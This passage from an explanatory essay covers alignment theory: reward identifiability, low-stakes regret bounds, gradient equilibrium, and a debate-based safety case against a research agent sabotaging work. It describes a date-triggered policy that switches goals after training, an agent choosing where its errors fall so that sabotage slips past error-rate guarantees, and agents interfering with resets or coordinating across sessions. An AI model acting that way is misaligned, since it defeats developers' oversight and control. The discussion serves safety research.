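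In the grid, this would mean training with the coin in every possible position. "Reach the right wall" would no longer be in the class, because it makes the wrong move optimal when the coin is in the side square. "Reach the coin" would remain, along with the same reward multiplied by five and versions that penalise steps away from the coin. These all make the same action optimal in every covered state, so a developer could safely predict the model's behaviour there by assuming that its objective is to reach the coin.

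Reward functions in the class can lead to different behaviour if the environment starts to work differently. Suppose that pulling a lever turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either light, and another gives 101 for red and −99 for green. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the lever later always produces green, pulling it still earns 1 under the first function but earns −99 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, as here, behaviour in one environment may leave the average reward completely undetermined wherever the transition probabilities change.

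Observing the agent in many environments can shrink the class. Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the state and that an experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of these choices fit into one environment, so about 27 environments are enough for 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01.

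The agent has to act optimally in each of those environments. A policy trained in only one of them may not react to a change. Suppose one model stores the correct move for each square of the grid, and another learns what its controls do and plans a route to the coin. They behave identically throughout training. If someone swaps the left and right controls, the first keeps pressing "right" and moves away from the coin, while the second can infer the swap and press "left". A theorem about the optimal policy in the original environment applies equally to both models.

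Tabular Q-learning comes closest to certifying how a model works internally. Its table converges to the optimal action values, and the greedy policy chooses actions directly from that table, so we know what the numbers inside the model mean and how they affect its actions. We know this because the designer built the algorithm that way. We have no comparable account of what the internal numbers represent in a neural network produced by policy-gradient training.

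Full coverage also has to include everything the model can detect. Suppose the picture of the grid includes a clock. A policy that heads for the coin until a certain date and for the wall afterwards is optimal in every training episode before that date, even if those episodes include every possible position of the coin.

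## Safety arguments built on regret bounds and equilibria

Some safety arguments try to limit the total harm from a model's decisions without establishing what the model values. They rely on each wrong move doing little harm and on developers retraining the model soon after it starts to misbehave. Under these conditions, even a policy that heads for the wall after a certain date does little damage.

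### The low-stakes setting

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, considers a model that developers keep retraining on the decisions it faces in deployment. A situation is low-stakes if any small set of decisions has little effect, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. If the inputs change, the model may behave badly for a while, but training on the new inputs should correct it before the mistakes add up to much. The low-stakes assumption fails if an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

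The formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, if the model behaves like an aligned one from then on.
- k is the retraining delay. Developers have time to train on everything up to decision t before the model makes decision t + k.

The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by at most order ρk√T. This shortfall is the model's regret. With a constant factor of 1, the average loss per decision is at most

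ρk/√T.

For ρ = 1 and k = 100, that is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.001 after ten billion.

If the loss from one decision can reach 10⁸, the bound on the average loss after ten billion decisions is 100,000, and getting it down to 0.001 would take 10²⁶ decisions. The bound on the total loss, ρk√T, is never smaller than ρ, so it always allows at least one worst-case decision. In the example with ρ = 1, it allows ten million of them over ten billion decisions, which is tolerable only because the loss from each is so small.

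When one action can do irreparable damage, a learner needs a way to avoid acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw, 2025) studies a learner that can act or abstain on each input. Abstaining always earns 0, while the loss from acting has no limit. The learner acts only inside a trusted region, and only where its evidence does not already show that acting is harmful. Liaw proves that total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The proof assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards and that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The second assumption excludes the changes in input distribution that retraining is supposed to handle, and a deployed model may not always have a harmless way to abstain.

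### The step that needs convexity

Christiano first splits the total loss into the losses from individual decisions. Suppose an aligned model would achieve a utility of 100. The actual model's first decision reduces what an aligned successor could still achieve to 98, and its second reduces it to 97. The losses from those decisions are 2 and 1, and the losses from all the decisions add up to the total loss. Low regret on the individual decisions therefore implies a low total loss.

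The next step is to bound the sum of these costs, and this is where convexity comes in. Let x(t) be the model's parameters at decision t, u the parameters of a fixed aligned model, and g(t) the gradient of the loss at decision t. An update with step size η gives

|x(t+1) − u|² = |x(t) − u|² − 2η · g(t) · (x(t) − u) + η²|g(t)|².

If the loss is convex, the model's excess loss over u at decision t is at most g(t) · (x(t) − u). A costly decision then pulls the parameters towards u, apart from the small last term. The parameters can get closer to u by only a limited amount, so the total cost has a limit too. If D is the initial distance from u and no gradient is larger than G, adding up the updates gives

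regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

which equals DG√T for the best choice of η.

This proof works for any sequence of convex losses, including one chosen by an opponent. The trade-off, as Zinkevich explained in a 2003 paper quoted in Bueler's *Online optimization*, is that regret compares the learner with a single fixed choice of parameters. If the correct answer alternates between A and B and the model can't tell which comes next, the best fixed model is wrong half the time, so a model with zero regret can be too.

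Without convexity, a gradient step can move away from u, and regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose the loss function is the same at every decision and has two minima, with losses of 0 and 0.1. A run that settles in the worse minimum has a regret of 100,000 after a million decisions. With D = G = 1, the bound for convex losses would be 1,000.

Christiano acknowledges that the proof does not cover neural networks but expects a similar bound to hold, for three reasons. First, if SGD can't find the best parameters, that should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the relevant comparison is with the best model that SGD can learn. Second, any satisfactory alignment method has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. Third, the experiments known at the time were broadly consistent with the theory. These are reasons to expect low regret, but they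 do not certify it, and the second assumes that researchers have already solved a large part of the alignment problem.

The argument also assumes a perfect training objective. Christiano points out that even when every big change takes thousands of small steps, things could go badly wrong if people can't understand what each step does. Retraining would not correct this, because the people who supply the training signal would not recognise the mistakes.

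### Regret that falls due after deployment

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, raised a problem with regret bounds while discussing another of Christiano's proposals with him. If a model's regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, the model could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding the bound. Developers can't realistically use up this margin during training, so Dai did not see how the bound could justify trusting the next answer.

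A regret bound can permit a long run of mistakes. Take the bound 100√T from the example above, and suppose that each mistake adds a loss of 1 and that the aligned model makes none. After a million flawless decisions, the model could still get roughly the next 105,000 wrong without exceeding the bound.

Christiano replied that the bound applies to average performance on any sequence of questions. If it allowed 1,000 bad results in a row, 1,001 attempts would guarantee a good one, and would probably still take a tiny fraction of the training time. This works if developers can repeat a task and discard the bad results, but not for a decision that the model makes only once.

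Dai then argued that if the inputs changed, the model could incur the regret its bound still allowed at any time after deployment, and would need more human feedback to recover. If AI systems think much faster than people, developers would have to either slow them down or continue without enough oversight. Christiano agreed that the model could incur this regret later, as any machine-learning system could, but was fairly optimistic that a system could learn enough from people's answers to very simple questions to cope with new situations.

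In the low-stakes formula, slower feedback makes k larger. A model that makes ten times as many decisions while it waits for feedback needs 100 times as many decisions in total to reach the same average loss.

### Gradient equilibrium

Another guarantee for continual training does not need convexity. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, say that a run is in gradient equilibrium if

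(g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T)) / T → 0,

where g(t) is again the gradient at the model's current parameters. Gradient descent with a constant step size η achieves this whenever its parameters stay within a fixed region. Each update subtracts η · g(t), so the sum of the gradients is the total distance and direction moved, divided by −η. That sum stays bounded, and dividing it by T makes it vanish.

Gradient equilibrium neither implies low regret nor follows from it. If the loss is |x| at every step, a run that alternates between x = 1 and x = −1 has gradients of +1 and −1, which average to zero, but its loss is always 1. A run that moves through 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has an average loss that tends to 0, but its gradient is always 1. For a non-convex loss, a run can also be in gradient equilibrium at a bad local minimum or a saddle point.

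Angelopoulos and colleagues show both properties in an experiment where they predict random numbers from a standard normal distribution using a constant step size of 0.2. The average prediction error went to zero, but the average regret did not. The average regret should approach about 0.056, according to the variance formula from the section on constant steps.

For squared loss, gradient equilibrium means that the average prediction matches the average outcome in the long run, however the data change. A developer could use this to correct a monitor that estimates the probability that each of a model's answers is wrong. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the monitor's estimates will average 10% in the long run. But the monitor could also reach that average by assigning 0% to every wrong answer and about 11% to every correct one. Angelopoulos and colleagues can also remove the average error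 within chosen groups, such as patients of each marital status in a hospital data set, but a developer has to know which groups matter.

### The debate safety case

Alignment researchers at UK AISI combine the low-stakes argument with what they call asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data.

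*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

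Two models, Alice and Bob, are trained by debating each other. Alice answers a question and breaks the supporting argument into subclaims. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, and Alice chooses one that Bob has supposedly misjudged, which becomes the next topic. This continues until the claim is simple enough for a judge that simulates human judgement. In earlier versions of debate, Bob had to find the flaw in a false argument, so Alice could win with an argument so complicated that neither model could find the flaw. In this version, Bob can answer such an argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims.

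The safety case has four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Retraining during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The second claim depends partly on the judge, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. The third and fourth use the low-stakes argument. Since even an equilibrium allows some mistakes, the bound on total loss becomes

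ρk√T + ρε′T,

up to constant factors. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, each term contributes 0.001 to the average loss after ten billion decisions. Longer deployment shrinks the first contribution but not the second.

### From a local to a global equilibrium

In a global equilibrium, neither debater can raise its expected payoff by switching to any other policy. In an approximate global equilibrium, any such gain is small. A local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes to the parameters. To support the first claim, developers would have to show that a suitable equilibrium exists for models with realistic computing power, that training has reached a local equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is approximately global.

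Buhl and colleagues suggest two checks as evidence that training has converged, namely that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Both checks are weak. In the two-action example from the section on reinforcement learning, the reward curve was flat for millions of updates while the policy almost always took the worse action. Win rates in a debate are even harder to interpret, because they stay the same if both debaters improve at the same pace.

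Even perfect evidence of a local equilibrium would not guarantee honest arguments. Suppose that Bob's policy has one parameter, b. At b = −1, Bob looks for awkward wording and catches 30% of false arguments. At b = +1, he checks the calculations and catches 90%. At any value in between, he catches fewer than 30%. When Alice argues honestly, she wins 50% of debates, whatever Bob does.

If Bob is at −1, false arguments win 70% of the time, so Alice learns to use them. No small change helps Bob, and honesty would lower Alice's win rate by 20 percentage points, so training stops. But Bob could raise his win rate by 60 points by moving to +1, and Alice would then do better with honest arguments. A proof that the agent is honest in every approximate global equilibrium would not apply to this pair of models.

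Buhl and colleagues cite a result that equilibria of some games are easy to compute when a table lists every strategy. They call this weak evidence that training can find the right equilibrium, because their game has no such table. They also have no good evidence that SGD will avoid getting stuck in a local minimum. A model might even avoid exploring strategies that training would reward. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

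Regret bounds could in principle supply the missing step. If both players in a zero-sum game have an average regret of at most r against every alternative policy, neither can gain more than 2r by deviating from the pair's average play over the run. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier papers that apply this idea to debate. Those papers give the debaters an oracle that solves an optimisation problem over all possible arguments, so they assume away the difficulty that kept Bob at −1. The guarantee also applies to play averaged over the run, not to the final pair of models.

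The gap was still open in June 2026, when several of the researchers behind the safety case helped to found a new organisation, Resolution. In its launch statement, Resolution notes that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about training and to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible, rather than to prove asymptotic guarantees for neural networks. One of its research topics is "reachable equilibria", since debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe ones. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told 80,000 Hours that models couldn't sustain a back-and-forth argument for more than a few turns, so current experiments provide little evidence about debates between much stronger models.

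Theory also gives a reason to doubt that training favours the policy with the lowest regret. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning and finds that the posterior can favour a simpler policy over one with lower regret, though the link between the posterior and SGD is again only an analogy.

### Random and strategic errors

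Learning theory usually treats the errors that remain after training as random draws from the data distribution. UK AISI warns that the worst case for safety is a model that can choose where those errors occur. In that case, an error rate of ε provides much less protection.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a session, sabotage requires five specific bad actions, and the agent's error rate per action, ε, is 0.0001. The agent then makes one error per session on average. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of sessions contain five or more, and those errors are unlikely to include the five that sabotage requires. A strategic agent with the same error rate could make no errors in 80% of sessions and exactly the required five in the other 20%. To limit sabotage by such an agent to at most 1% of sessions, ε would have to be 20 times smaller.

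Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible result. Their fourth claim therefore depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires and how many the error rate allows in one session. They also reset the data centre so that errors can't accumulate, but acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset or coordinate across sessions.

As a further check, developers would use a paper only if it passes several debates. If each debate has an independent 1% chance of approving a false paper, the chance that three debates all approve it is one in a million. But if 1% of false papers exploit a bias that all the judges share, those papers will pass however many debates are held.

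### Stronger debate protocols

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case before a proof for its debate protocol had appeared. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) supplied one, and a July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem. Under the theorem, an honest Alice can always win if she has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Against a dishonest Alice, Bob can win on average with comparable computing power, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject true answers that lack a stable argument.

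This guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds only on average over questions, so Alice might still win with false answers on a few of them. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so it may have to change whenever Alice's does.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by picking one of them at random. If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion,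 so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

With five levels of subclaims like this, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates raise this to 99%. Checking every branch would mean examining 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. If Bob follows the protocol, Alice can't gain by saving false answers for particular questions, because the guarantee applies to each question separately. This deals with one kind of strategic error, provided the human judgements are correct. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each debater's best strategy doesn't depend on the other's, but they don't prove that training finds these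 strategies. In the example above, whatever Alice did, +1 was at least as good for Bob as any other value, yet training still left him at −1.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

Lechner and colleagues study the learning process directly. In each round, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question, a Responder argues against the answer, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge will respond to their arguments. If the judge is reliable, the number of wrong answers is at most the Proposer's regret plus the Responder's. The Responder's regret leaves out rounds that the Proposer wins with a correct answer and an argument that no reply could defeat.

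This distinction matters because the Responder cannot win some rounds. In the worst case it loses every round, so every strategy, including always conceding, is equally good at minimising worst-case losses. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one question and two possible arguments. The first argument always leads the judge to the correct answer, and the second leads the judge to accept whatever the Responder says. The Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the Responder concedes, the Proposer wins every round and never changes its answer, so someone who looked only at the Proposer's win rate would conclude that training had succeeded.

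In this example, a Responder that minimises regret always contests the answer, which reduces the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. But in another example, debaters that minimise worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn the answer make at most one mistake.

Faulty verdicts cause more mistakes here than in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers. Let d be the most mistakes that the best cooperative strategy can make with a reliable judge. In some problems, m faulty verdicts lead to at least order d·m mistakes. With d = 10 and 1,000 faulty verdicts, that is about 10,000 mistakes, ignoring constants. The corresponding bound for ordinary online learning is about 1,100.

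Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out during training, leaving only systematic errors as a concern. But Lechner and colleagues construct a problem where, if a random 1% of verdicts are faulty, the debaters get at least 1.5% of answers wrong on average, whatever strategy they use and however long they train.
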